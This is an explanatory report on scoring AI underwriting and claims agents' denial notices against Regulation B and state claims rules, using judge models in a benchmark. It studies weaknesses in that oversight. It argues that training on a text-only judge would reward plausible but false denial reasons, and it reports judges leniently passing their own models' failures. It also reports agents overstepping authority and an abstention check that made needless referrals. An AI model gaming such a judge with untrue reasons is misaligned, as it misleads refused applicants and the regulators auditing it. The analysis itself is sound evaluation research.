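# Compliance reconstruction: judging AI credit and insurance decisions against Regulation B and claims rules

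## Credit denials, claim denials and judge models: the background

When a lender in the United States refuses a loan, or an insurer refuses a claim, the law sets out what the company must tell the person and which records it must keep. AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and look up information along the way, can do much of the work behind such a decision and write the explanation. Compliance reconstruction, a measure introduced in April 2026 with a benchmark called LongHorizon-Bench, tests whether the written result meets the governing rule. A second language model makes that judgment after reading only what the agent wrote. How much the second model can find out depends on what companies put in writing for the person and what they keep in internal records.

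### A refused loan and a refused claim

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a car loan, and the bank turns her down because her debts are too large for her income. The bank has to send her an adverse action notice, which a lender must give after refusing credit or worsening its terms. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the lending rule, publishes sample forms in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. On the first form, the bank describes the credit she wanted and the action it took. It also ticks its principal reasons, the specific main reasons for the refusal, on a list of 23 that has a line for any others. In her case, it ticks "Excessive obligations in relation to income". If the bank used a credit report or a credit score, it adds the details. The form ends with a standard paragraph on discrimination. A bank may instead send a shorter letter that leaves out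 the reasons but offers to supply them if she asks within 60 days.

The applicant does not get the bank's file. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which examines banks, explains the record-keeping duty in a chapter of its examiners' manual, *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024). For 25 months, the bank must keep her application, any other written or recorded information it used to evaluate it, copies of what it sent her, and any written complaint of discrimination she makes. The file should include her pay slips, the credit report and the calculation comparing her debts with her income.

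Now suppose a homeowner in California claims for a ruined kitchen floor, and the insurer refuses because the policy excludes slow leaks. The state's regulation, quoted in *Know the Regs to Use the Regs* on the law firm blog Property Insurance Coverage Law, gives the insurer 40 calendar days from proof of claim to accept or deny. A denial must be in writing and list all its bases. The insurer also keeps a claim file, which is much longer than the denial letter the homeowner receives. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Section 2695.3*, that file must hold every document, note and work paper that reasonably pertains to the claim, in enough detail that "pertinent events and the dates of the events can be reconstructed". New Hampshire's statute, as reproduced on Counsel Stack, has nearly the same wording and requires a property file to include, among other things, adjusters' logs, inspection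 reports, estimates and correspondence with the policyholder.

Insurance regulators already had a kind of reconstruction in mind, based on the claim file. Compliance reconstruction instead works from the agent's written output. If the plumber's report in the file describes a burst pipe and the letter describes a slow leak, someone who reads only the letter can't notice the discrepancy.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

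The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race or color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, or the good-faith exercise of rights under the Consumer Credit Protection Act. Regulation B, at 12 CFR part 1002, implements the Act by governing what a lender may ask, how it may weigh the answers, what it must tell a refused applicant and how long it must keep records. It protects business borrowers as well as consumers, though the notice rules for businesses are looser. The CFPB's official interpretation of the regulation, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, applies the Act and the regulation to every method of credit evaluation, whether a person or a scoring system judges the application. The same rules therefore apply whether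 the decision-maker is a loan officer or an AI agent. A note on the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, a since-archived post about machine learning, states more bluntly that lenders may not use technology for which they cannot provide accurate reasons.

Several federal agencies enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and each adverse action notice must name the one responsible for that lender. Examiners review approved and denied files during routine examinations. The Attorney General can investigate, and a lender can also face a civil suit under the Act.

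Until 2026, Regulation B contained the "effects test", under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Lawyers call this disparate impact. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed the test and stated that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to the summary on its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. None of the three changes concerns the notice. The rule took effect in July. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission ended its own enforcement of disparate-impact claims in August.

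The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent the plaintiffs. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* cautions lenders against dropping disparate-impact analysis, because disparate-impact liability remains in force under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. California's legislature has also passed a bill to increase state enforcement, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026).

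Insurance has no federal regulator comparable to those for banks, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023) explains; each state licenses and supervises insurers through its own department. Congress confirmed this arrangement in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) quotes as protecting state insurance law from being overridden by general federal statutes. The NAIC drafts model laws, which have no legal force until a state enacts them. The claims rules, meaning the state laws and regulations on how insurers must handle, explain and document claims, therefore differ from state to state, and identifying the rule that governs a claim denial requires knowing the state. Health insurance is a partial exception because federal law regulates it much more extensively.

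State commissioners enforce these rules, often by counting alleged violations. In its *Order to Show Cause and Accusation*, the California Department of Insurance accused an insurer and its adjuster of failing at least 40 times to adopt and implement reasonable standards for promptly investigating and processing claims, and of failing at least four times to settle when liability had become reasonably clear.

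ECOA does not govern claim decisions. Under the CFPB commentary, a transaction is credit if it carries a right to defer payment of a debt. The homeowner with the ruined floor wants the insurer to pay what the policy promises; she is not asking to defer a debt. A judge model that scored her denial letter against Regulation B would be applying the wrong law.

### What an AI agent does in this work

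Underwriting means deciding whether to take on a loan or an insurance risk, and on what terms. Underwriters were using machine learning before language models. The CFPB post mentions Upstart, which uses machine learning in its credit decisions and had received a no-action letter from the agency. A typical scoring model produces a number, and the lender then has to work out which factors lowered it before filling in the notice. An agent built on a language model reads the documents, queries databases and drafts a recommendation with the reasons for it in prose. Having the reasons written out is convenient, and it is also why someone might try to check compliance by reading what the agent wrote.

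Roy and Singh (2026) describe such a system in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*. It is a research prototype, tested on a dataset and not on an insurer's live business. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, takes in a company's application for cover with its inspection reports and financial statements, retrieves the relevant passages of the underwriting manual, and drafts one of three recommendations: bind (insure), decline or refer. A second copy of the same model then reviews the draft skeptically. It checks every stated fact against the application, lists its objections by severity, and marks the draft as approved or in need of revision. The agent can revise the draft once. A human underwriter then accepts, changes or overrides the recommendation, and only the underwriter can bind the insurer.

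Roy and Singh tested the agent and its critic on 500 cases for which experienced underwriters had agreed on the right decision. The agent matched the experts in 92 percent of cases alone and in 96 percent with the critic. The share of outputs with unsupported claims fell from 11.3 to 3.8 percent. The agent overstepped its authority in three cases without the critic and in none with it. These are good results for a critic that shares all the agent's blind spots, but those blind spots also limit what it can catch, because the model may well misread the same clause in both roles.

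An agent handling insurance claims would do similar work with different documents. It would read the notice of loss, the inspection report and the policy, find the governing clause, and draft a payment or a denial letter. It is harder to say how often AI makes the final decision in credit or insurance. Roy and Singh write that full automation of decisions remains rare in commercial underwriting, where insurers began by automating application sorting, data extraction and fraud detection. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* (2026), however, describes AI systems as already determining creditworthiness and setting prices in consumer finance. In the organization's autumn 2025 survey of 4,073 American adults, only 8 percent thought that current laws adequately protect them.

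### How a judge model scores an output

A judge model is a language model that scores another model's output. It uses a rubric, which is a list of questions about the output, each with a pass-or-fail rule. Bank examiners have used something similar for years. The FDIC manual ends with a checklist that has columns for "Yes", "No" and "Basis for Conclusion", and a "No" means an apparent violation. For one item, examiners check whether the notices in denied files contain a written statement of specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to one.

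A program can run that item as an automatic test by giving the judge model the text of a notice, the question and the rule for passing. The judge returns a verdict in a fixed format, usually with a sentence of justification. The program can repeat this for a few hundred notices and report the share that passed.

How much a judge model has to decide depends on how specific the rubric is. Under Regulation B, "Excessive obligations in relation to income" is a specific reason for denying credit, but "You did not meet our internal standards" is not, because the regulation expressly treats such a statement as insufficient. A judge given a rubric that spells this out has little left to decide. If the rubric's only question is whether the notice complies with Regulation B, the judge has to recall the regulation, pick the provision (one specific requirement in a statute, regulation or policy) and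 interpret it before assessing the letter.

A judge model's answer depends on its input as much as on the question. The examiners' checklist also covers whether the bank notified the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. An examiner can check this from the file, but a judge model given only the notice can't, because it has the date of the notice but not the date the bank received the completed application.

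Some judges also receive a reference answer, which the test's designers treat as correct. Each of Roy and Singh's 500 cases came with one, the experts' agreed decision, and the judge only had to compare the agent's answer with it. If the agent wrote "decline" and the experts wrote "bind", the agent was wrong. Most of the difficulty lies in preparing the reference answers, and any mistake the experts made affects the score. Without a reference answer, the judge applies the rule to the text on its own understanding. This takes less preparation and works on denials no expert has ever looked at, but it risks a false pass, where the judge scores a non-compliant output as compliant. The test itself can't reveal false passes, so somebody has to check a sample of the verdicts by other means.

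### Four questions about one denial

People who ask whether an AI denial was "compliant" may mean any of four questions, and the answer for the refused car loan can differ for each.

*Was the decision right?* Suppose the bank's agent counted the woman's student loan twice, and she would have qualified with the correct total. The refusal was a mistake, even though the notice is complete and gives the actual reason she was refused. A reviewer could find the error only with the underlying figures or a reference answer from someone who has worked through them.

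*Does the text satisfy the rule?* If the bank's arithmetic is correct and its refusal is sound, but it tells the applicant only that she did not meet its internal standards, the notice is still unlawful. Roy and Singh's results show how easily a correct decision can come with inadequate documentation, even from professionals. Their human underwriters scored 100 percent on decisions by definition, since human decisions were the reference. The same manual process scored 62 percent on completeness of evidence, against 91 percent for the agent with its critic.

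*Are the stated reasons the real ones?* Suppose the bank ticks "Excessive obligations in relation to income", but the agent actually denied her because she had lived at her address too briefly. The notice reads exactly as it would if the ticked reason were the real one, so a judge that reads only the notice must give the same verdict in either case. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Regulation B therefore requires the reasons to be true, but the notice alone can't show whether they are. Researchers call the match between stated reasons and what actually produced a decision faithfulness, and to measure it they need some access to the process that made the decision.

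*Is the whole practice lawful?* Finally, suppose the bank used correct figures and gave her a specific, true reason for the refusal, but it regularly waives its debt limit for men in her position. That is disparate treatment. The CFPB commentary gives the close parallel of a creditor that relaxes its standards for a nonminority applicant but not for a similarly situated minority applicant. An investigator finds this by comparing her file with the men's. If the bank waives the limit for nobody, but the limit excludes one protected group far more often than others, the issue is disparate impact, and since July 2026 the answer may depend on whether she sues under Regulation B or state law.

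## Compliance reconstruction in LongHorizon-Bench

Scoring an AI agent only on whether it reached the right decision doesn't assess the letter it wrote. *Four-Axis Decision Alignment for Long-Horizon Enterprise AI Agents* (Srinivasan, 2026) proposes scoring the decision and the letter separately, along with the agent's facts, its reasoning, and whether it holds back when the evidence is thin. Srinivasan built LongHorizon-Bench to test this approach. In a long-horizon task, such as mortgage underwriting or claims handling, the agent works through many documents before it decides and must retain the important details from the early ones.

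### Four axes and a decision score

The four axes are factual precision, reasoning coherence, compliance reconstruction and calibrated abstention, and Srinivasan reports decision accuracy beside them. Each case has a reference answer, which lists the right decision, the facts the output must contain, the reasoning steps it must support and any provisions it must cite. Four of the five scores are then simple shares:

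- Factual precision (FRP) = required facts that the output reproduces exactly ÷ all required facts
- Reasoning coherence (RCS) = required reasoning steps that the judge model finds supported by the output ÷ all required steps
- Compliance reconstruction (CRR) = denials whose output the judge model finds compliant ÷ all denials
- Decision accuracy (EDA) = cases where the agent's decision matches the reference decision ÷ all cases

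An agent that may abstain can raise its accuracy by deciding fewer cases, so evaluating it takes more than one number. If it decides C of N cases and gets A of them right, its commit rate is C/N and its accuracy on decided cases is A/C. Srinivasan also reports A/N, which counts every abstention as a mistake.

One of the two worked examples is a mortgage application. The required facts are six numbers, including an income of $147,500, a credit score of 779 and debt payments equal to 33.4 percent of income. The agent's output contained all six, so factual precision was 1.00. The reference answer also required two reasoning steps. One attributed an employment gap to documented medical leave, and the other named the credit score and the debt ratio as the main quantitative factors. The judge found only the second in the output, so reasoning coherence was 0.50. The agent's decision to approve the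 loan matched the reference answer, so decision accuracy was 1.00.

### How the judge decides compliance

For compliance, the judge model receives the agent's decision, the memo explaining it and the notice to the applicant or policyholder. The agent's version is hidden from the judge, so it can't favor one version by name. The judge gives a pass or fail on one question grounded in the governing rule.

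The loan cases use Regulation B's requirement to state the principal reasons for a decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces this requirement to Congress's 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In the claim cases, the denial letter must cite the policy provision behind the refusal. The second worked example is a homeowner's claim for a cracked foundation, with repairs estimated at $16,000. The agent denied it under Exclusion 9, which covers settling and cracking of foundations, and scored 1.00 on compliance because the letter named that exclusion.

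A text search for "Exclusion 9" would have produced the same verdict, because someone had already identified Exclusion 9 as the provision to look for. A companion paper, *Stateless Decision Memory for Enterprise AI Agents* (Srinivasan, 2026), describes the judge's rubrics as specific to each case. An insurer checking live denials would have no such rubric, so its judge would need the policy and the facts of the loss to find the right exclusion.

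### Ten cases, with the decision written first

The benchmark's main experiments use ten synthetic cases, five loans and five claims. A loan case includes two or three years of income documents, several months of bank statements, a credit report, property papers and a few rounds of correspondence about issues such as a large unexplained deposit. A claim case includes the policy, the first notice of loss, adjuster's notes, supporting documents such as repair estimates or police reports, and letters from the claimant. Each file has about 27,000 characters in 82 to 96 pieces.

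Srinivasan created each case by first choosing a decision and its reasons, then generating documents that would plausibly lead an expert to that decision. This method guarantees that the file contains every fact used in scoring, and it avoids disputes about the right answer. Real lending data wouldn't work because the public datasets record outcomes without the documents behind them.

The drawback is that every case can be resolved from its documents. Real underwriters also see applications with a missing tax return, or with two conflicting documents and no letter to explain the conflict, and some of the hardest notices to write are for those applications. Srinivasan concedes that synthetic correspondence cannot reproduce the ambiguity of real customers' letters.

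### Six memory designs

Srinivasan used the cases to compare six ways for an agent to remember a file. All six ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, and differed only in how they reduced the documents to the text available when the agent made its decision.

- Summary: the model keeps a running summary and rewrites it as each document arrives, under an instruction to preserve facts.
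- Retrieval: the agent stores the raw documents and, when it has to decide, pulls up the passages that best match the task by keyword.
- Typed routing: a classifier sends factual passages to a searchable store and passages of reasoning to a summarizer.
- Misrouted: the same classifier sends each kind of passage to the wrong place, as a check on whether the sorting matters.
- Schema-anchored: the model fills in a fixed form with slots for facts, reasoning and open questions, and rewrites the whole form when it overflows.
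- Projection: the agent saves every document unedited in a log, and a single model call at the end extracts what the decision needs.

The memory could hold half of the file under the loose budget, a fifth under the moderate one and a twentieth under the tight one. These limits are artificial, since an average case has only 6,690 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and Srinivasan puts the capacity of current Anthropic models at about a million. The tight budget stands in for a much longer file or a system that has to limit its token use.

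### The results

The averages below combine the budgets each design ran under. A "run" is one case at one budget.

| Memory design | FRP | RCS | EDA | CRR | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 30 |
| Retrieval | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 30 |
| Typed routing | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 30 |
| Misrouted | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Schema-anchored | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5 |
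| Projection | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 25 |

The summary design beat retrieval on factual precision by 38 to 93 points, depending on the budget. Before running the tests, Srinivasan had registered a prediction that it would trail by at least 15 points because summarizing would lose exact figures. Keyword search repeatedly returned passages on the right subject that lacked the needed number, while the summarizer, which was instructed to preserve facts, mostly kept them. Typed routing trailed the better of the two simple designs by 20 to 70 points on decision accuracy, although Srinivasan had expected it to be the most accurate.

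Srinivasan's first argument for separate axes is the reversal on facts, which an accuracy figure alone would have hidden. That is fair for factual precision, but the table gives less support for a separate compliance axis. Ranking the six designs by CRR produces the same order as ranking them by decision accuracy, apart from a tie between the summary and schema-anchored designs. Srinivasan calls the axes orthogonal, meaning that an agent can fail on any one of them alone. This is true by definition, and the refused car loan showed that a sound decision can come with an unlawful notice. In these data, though, the scores mostly rise and fall together. The companion paper relies on this when it cites the way judged scores track unjudged ones as a sign that the judge isn't biased.

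The averages also cover different conditions. Both designs average 0.80 on compliance, but the schema-anchored design ran only under the moderate budget, where the summary design scored 1.00. The summary design also scored 1.00 under the loose budget, and its average is lower only because it scored 0.40 under the tight one.

The fairest comparison is therefore between projection and summary on the same ten cases under the tight budget. Projection scored 0.90 on compliance and 1.00 on decision accuracy, while summary scored 0.40 and 0.50. Summary probably did worse because it has to discard information after each of some 80 or 90 documents, whereas projection compresses the complete log once.

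The p-value for the compliance gap is 0.062. It comes from a permutation test, which measures how often a gap this large would appear if the two designs' labels were swapped at random within each case. If only projection passed on five cases and only the other design passed on none, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)^5, or 0.0625, the lowest value five disagreements can produce. The direction is therefore as consistent as it could be, but the result rests on about five letters. The evidence for the gap in factual precision, which is measured on a finer scale than pass or fail, is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.002.

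### What a compliance score of 0.80 means

CRR is meant for denials, but the approved mortgage was given a compliance score too, 1.00, with the explanation that the approval was "trivially compliant". An approved applicant needs no adverse action notice, so there was nothing to check. Srinivasan remarks that compliance matters specifically for denials, but the published averages cover every run, including approvals.

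Cases that pass automatically can raise the overall score considerably. For example, if half the cases passed automatically and scored 1.00, an overall score of 0.80 would mean a score of only 0.60 on denials. The paper doesn't say how many of the ten cases are denials, so readers can't correct the score exactly.

Under the loose and moderate budgets, the summary design passed on all ten cases, so every denial passed, whatever the mix of approvals and denials. Under the tight budget it passed on four, for a reported score of 0.40. If four of the ten cases were approvals that passed automatically, then all six denials failed. If all ten were denials, four were still compliant. A company deciding whether to deploy the agent would want to know which was the case.

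Small samples add a second difficulty. The schema-anchored design's 0.80 is four passes in five. The usual margin-of-error formula gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.45 to 1.15, but a share can't exceed 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) documents this problem for small tests of language models and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail data. For four passes in five, that interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.96, so the design could fail most of the time or almost never.

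The summary design passed 24 of 30 runs, a rate of 0.80, with a narrower interval of about 0.63 to 0.90. This interval understates the uncertainty because the 30 runs are ten cases repeated under three budgets, and a letter that is easy to write under one budget will often be easy under another. Srinivasan calls the study a pilot and claims only that the results point in a consistent direction.

Oddly, the table also shows that retrieval scored higher on compliance (0.57) than on decision accuracy (0.37). About 17 of its 30 outputs passed the compliance check but only 11 had the right decision, so at least six passed with the wrong decision. This can happen in two ways. The agent may refuse a loan it should have approved but still send a notice that satisfies the rule, which a check of the notice's text should pass. Or the agent may approve a loan it should have refused, in which case no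 notice is due and the output may pass without any check. The published averages don't show how many outputs fall into each case.

More troubling, retrieval's outputs in the same row contained about one required fact in twenty, yet over half of those outputs passed on compliance. Automatic passes may account for most of this. If they don't, the judge was accepting notices from an agent that had hardly any of the applicant's figures to work from.

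### The same model as agent and judge

Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and judged the outputs. Models used as judges tend to be lenient with their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this tendency for pass-or-fail rubrics like the ones here. For outputs that had failed a requirement, it compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

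The study's twelve judges included Claude Haiku 4.5. On programming tasks, it was 1.71 times as likely to pass its own failures as other models' failures. On tasks about following instructions to the letter, the ratio was 1.15, with an interval that included no effect. On medical conversations, where the rubrics call for more judgment, the ratio was 0.90, so the model was slightly stricter with its own failures. Nobody has measured the ratio for adverse action notices, which share features with all three kinds of task. This evidence doesn't show whether self-preference inflated the CRR figures, or by how much.

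Hiding the memory design from the judge doesn't address this, because the same model wrote the output in every design. If the judge was lenient, it probably raised all six scores and had less effect on their order. Hiding which model wrote the output wouldn't help much either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doing so removed only about 8 percent of the bias in a test with medical questions. The judges apparently responded to the kind of answer they would have given themselves, whether or not the model was named.

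Mistakes that a judge shares with the model it grades may distort scores more than favoritism does. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have made the same error. This inflates the scores of weaker models, and especially of models from the judge's own provider.

Srinivasan also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model from the same company as the first, rescore 150 outputs covering five designs, ten cases and three budgets. The two judges' compliance scores had a correlation of 0.96 and differed by 0.02 on average, or three changed verdicts in 150 if every verdict is a pass or a fail. Their reasoning coherence scores agreed less, with a correlation of 0.55 and an average difference of 0.13, although the summary design still scored higher than retrieval in 80 percent of the paired cases.

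The two judges' close agreement is hard to interpret as agreement about compliance, because the second judge read only the start of each rationale. Srinivasan had saved just the first 220 characters, about two sentences, and ran the comparison on those. In the foundation claim, the letter had passed because it named Exclusion 9, but the saved text breaks off while describing the engineer's report, before any mention of that exclusion, so the second judge couldn't check for it. Automatic passes for approvals would also raise agreement between the judges without either of them assessing a notice.

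The truncation may have affected the original scores too. Srinivasan attributes the approved mortgage's reasoning score of 0.50 to the 220-character limit, which cut off the explanation of the employment gap. But the judge gave the foundation claim full marks for reasoning, including the step that places the loss under Exclusion 9, which is also missing from that claim's preview. The explanations for the two scores are inconsistent unless the judge received more of some outputs than of others.

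Even with full texts, agreement between two judge models would be weak evidence that either was right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured judges' errors against trusted labels and found that the most accurate models shared the most mistakes. Three leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and by one standard calculation the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing a second judge from another company would therefore have helped less than one might hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern in rubric scoring, where judges agreed with each other more than with human raters.

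Nobody qualified to judge notices under Regulation B or denial letters under a state's claims rules labelled any of the pilot's outputs, so the number of false passes is unknown. Two compliance lawyers could produce a first estimate by reading thirty denials in full.

### Whether compliance is a form of alignment

Srinivasan intends the measure to test alignment as well as compliance. Research on AI alignment has mostly dealt with what a model says, such as whether its answers are harmless and truthful. An agent can give harmless, truthful answers and still deny a loan with a notice that breaks the law. Srinivasan defines alignment as acting by the values and standards of the system in which the agent operates. In regulated work, those standards are set out in regulations, so an agent that fails to meet them is misaligned with the institution it serves.

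One objection is that compliance is a deployment matter, since lawyers already review a bank's forms and procedures before launch, and a general-purpose model doesn't have bad values just because it has never learned to fill in an adverse action notice. Srinivasan replies that the label determines who deals with the problem and when. If compliance is left to deployment, it waits for legal review at the end, but if it is treated as part of alignment, developers will measure it during evaluation and train models to improve on it, as they do with harmlessness.

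The practical half of this reply is stronger than the definition and doesn't depend on it, since developers can test notices early whatever they call the property. The definition is a problem when the law requires something the institution doesn't want to do. Regulation B exists partly because lenders, left alone, might prefer to explain less. An agent that faithfully served such a lender's preferences would write worse notices, so it would be aligned with the institution but not compliant with the rule.

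Training an agent on the score also carries a risk that reporting the score does not. The judge reads only the text, so a plausible false reason gets the same reward as the true one. Over many rounds of training, the agent would learn to write what the judge passes. Unless the reasons are also checked for truth, the notices could become more specific and polished without becoming more truthful.

Srinivasan makes the same argument for abstention. A loan officer would usually rather receive a doubtful file for review than have an agent guess, but ordinary accuracy scoring requires a decision on every case, which rewards guessing. All six designs decided every case. Srinivasan then added a check to the summary design that sent a case to a human if any required item seemed missing. Under the moderate budget, it decided two cases out of ten, both correctly. The plain summary design had decided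 all ten correctly, so the check only added eight needless referrals. Loosening the check raised the share of cases decided to 0.70, still without an error. The cases were too easy to show whether an agent can tell a doubtful file from a clear one, and Srinivasan leaves a harder set to future work.

### Replaying a decision from its log

Srinivasan argues in the companion paper that if a regulator asks about a denial six months later, the company should be able to replay the decision by running the same file through the same system and getting the same result. This is awkward with a running summary, because the memory on which the agent based its decision came from 82 to 96 successive model calls, and a small variation in an early call can carry through to the end. With the projection design, the company keeps the unedited log and rebuilds the memory with one call. A second call produces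 the decision, so an auditor has two calls to inspect, compared with 83 to 97 for the summary design.

Accountants and banks have long kept records this way, adding entries to a log without changing earlier ones and calculating every balance from it. Srinivasan credits the idea to that tradition. Others have also applied it to agents. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system in which the log is the authoritative record and the agent's working memory is calculated from it.

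Replay works perfectly if the model always returns the same text for the same input. To test this, Srinivasan rebuilt the memory ten times for each of three full-length cases, with the model's temperature, which controls random variation, set to zero. Every case produced ten different texts. The texts were 4,000 to 6,000 characters long, but Srinivasan measured the size of the differences only in the first 200 characters, which were identical. The test therefore doesn't show how much the rest varied or whether any of the variation would have changed a decision or a notice. On two shorter cases, projection produced six distinct texts in ten attempts each time. The summary design produced nine on one case and five on the other, so projection had no clear advantage there.

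Srinivasan acknowledges that, besides keeping the log, a company that wants exact replay would have to run the model itself or find a provider that guarantees identical output, and keep the same model version available. A lender that must retain application records for 25 months would therefore have to keep an old model running for at least that long. The remaining claim, that one variable call is easier to control than ninety, is sound engineering and doesn't depend on the test.

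A replayable log would still provide only part of what an audit needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists five conditions for a defensible verdict on an agent's conduct. An auditor must be able to recover the action, know the circumstances in which the agent took it, check it against a stated policy, identify who or what was responsible, and trust that nobody has altered the record. Projection helps with the first two. The log has to be protected from alteration by other means, and someone still has to state the policy precisely enough to check actions against it.

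Another, easier precaution is to save everything the agent wrote at the time. A replay can only approximate the letter an applicant received, and Regulation B already requires lenders to keep a copy of the original. In the LongHorizon-Bench pilot, Srinivasan kept only 220 characters of each rationale, so a lawyer who wanted to check the judge's verdicts today would have to run the experiment again and would be reading different letters.

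## Scoring a loan denial against Regulation B

The judge model in LongHorizon-Bench gave each loan denial a single pass or fail. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which governs denial notices, contains about ten requirements, and a lender that fails any one of them has broken the rule. A rubric with one item per requirement shows which part of a notice failed. It also separates the requirements a judge can check by reading the notice from those that depend on evidence the judge hasn't seen.

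### One provision at a time

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* contains the regulation and its official comments. A lender that refuses a consumer loan must describe in writing the action it took. It may use any words that convey the refusal and need not write "adverse action". The notice must also contain the lender's name and address, the name and address of the federal agency that oversees it, and a standard paragraph on discrimination (the ECOA notice). The regulation supplies this paragraph, but the lender's version only has to be "substantially similar", so the lender may, for instance, add a reference to a state law.

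A lender that offers its reasons on request, instead of stating them in the denial notice, must tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask and that the lender then has 30 days to answer. The notice must also give the name, address and telephone number of the person or office to ask. A lender that chooses to give its reasons orally must also tell applicants that they have a right to written confirmation.

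Any reasons the lender states must be specific and must be the principal ones. The regulation expressly rejects explanations that merely cite the lender's internal standards or policies, or that say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score on the lender's scoring system. According to the comments, there is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

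The table turns these provisions into rubric items. The last two rows come from the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a separate federal statute on credit reports. "Decision model" means whatever produced the decision, whether a scoring formula, an AI agent or a loan officer.

| Requirement | Rule for a pass | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken | The notice describes the refusal in writing, in any words | Letter |
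| Lender's identity | Name and address appear | Letter |
| ECOA notice | Wording is substantially similar to the regulation's paragraph | Letter |
| Federal agency | The right agency for this lender appears, with its address | Letter and type of lender |
| Reasons, or the right to them | The notice states reasons, or offers them with both time limits and contact details | Letter |
| Specificity | Each reason names a factor; "internal standards" or a failed score is not enough | Letter |
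| Accuracy | The lender actually considered or scored the stated factors | Decision model |
| Completeness | No principal reason is missing | Decision model |
| Timing | The lender mailed or delivered the notice within the time limit | Clock |
| Credit report (FCRA) | If the lender used one, the notice identifies its source and the applicant's rights | Letter and file |
| Credit score (FCRA) | If the lender used one, the notice gives the score and its key factors | Letter and file |

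A judge can score five of the eleven items from the letter alone. The letter names a federal agency, but the judge needs to know what kind of lender sent the letter to tell whether that agency is the right one.

The 30-day limit runs from the completed application to the notification. Under the comments, an application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers, and notification occurs when the lender mails or delivers the notice. Suppose the woman applies for her car loan on June 1 and sends her last pay slip on June 10. If the bank normally considers that slip, it has until July 10. A letter dated July 8 that leaves the building on July 13 is late, even though its printed date is within the limit. A program can check this item without a judge model if it has a record of when each document arrived and when the letter went out.

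The accuracy and completeness items depend on how the lender decides. If the lender uses a scoring system, its reasons must be factors the system actually scored. If a person exercises judgment, the reasons must be factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. Many lenders combine the two methods, and then the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. An applicant who passes the scoring stage but fails a loan officer's review should receive reasons from the review, even if the scoring system covered the same factors. If the applicant's score falls in a gray band between approval and denial and the officer then denies the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

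An AI agent fits these categories awkwardly. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), reissued the comments on the regulation's definitions, which classify any system that doesn't meet certain statistical criteria as judgmental. An agent that reads documents and reasons its way to a recommendation is probably judgmental under that definition. But the comment on judgmental systems refers to factors reviewed by "the person making the decision". If an underwriter approves the agent's draft after reading only its summary, she may have reviewed fewer factors than the agent used. The comments don't address this case, so a lender would be wise to record both sets of factors.

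A judge that has only the letter should therefore have a third possible answer, "cannot tell". If the letter is faultless, the judge can report only that it found no defect in the text.

The judge also has to know which version of the rule applies, because applying the consumer rubric to every denial would fail many lawful ones. A business with revenue of $1 million or less can receive the decision orally, and the lender may tell the business about its right to reasons when the business applies. A larger business gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing within 60 days. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year can give every applicant the whole notification orally.

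### When the lender used a credit report

The FCRA disclosures apply when the lender based its decision even partly on information from outside the application and its own files. The CFPB's sample form states that the reporting agency played no part in the decision and can't explain it. The applicant can get a free copy of her report if she asks within 60 days, and can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. The form has spaces for the agency's name, address and toll-free number. This description relies on the copy of the form on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations.

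If the lender used a credit score, the notice must give the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. RegAlert's list of required contents also includes the date of the score and the name of whoever supplied it. The statute's definition, quoted in a CFPB (2024) circular on its sample forms, requires the key factors to appear in order of their effect on the score. A judge can count the factors but needs access to the scoring system to check their order.

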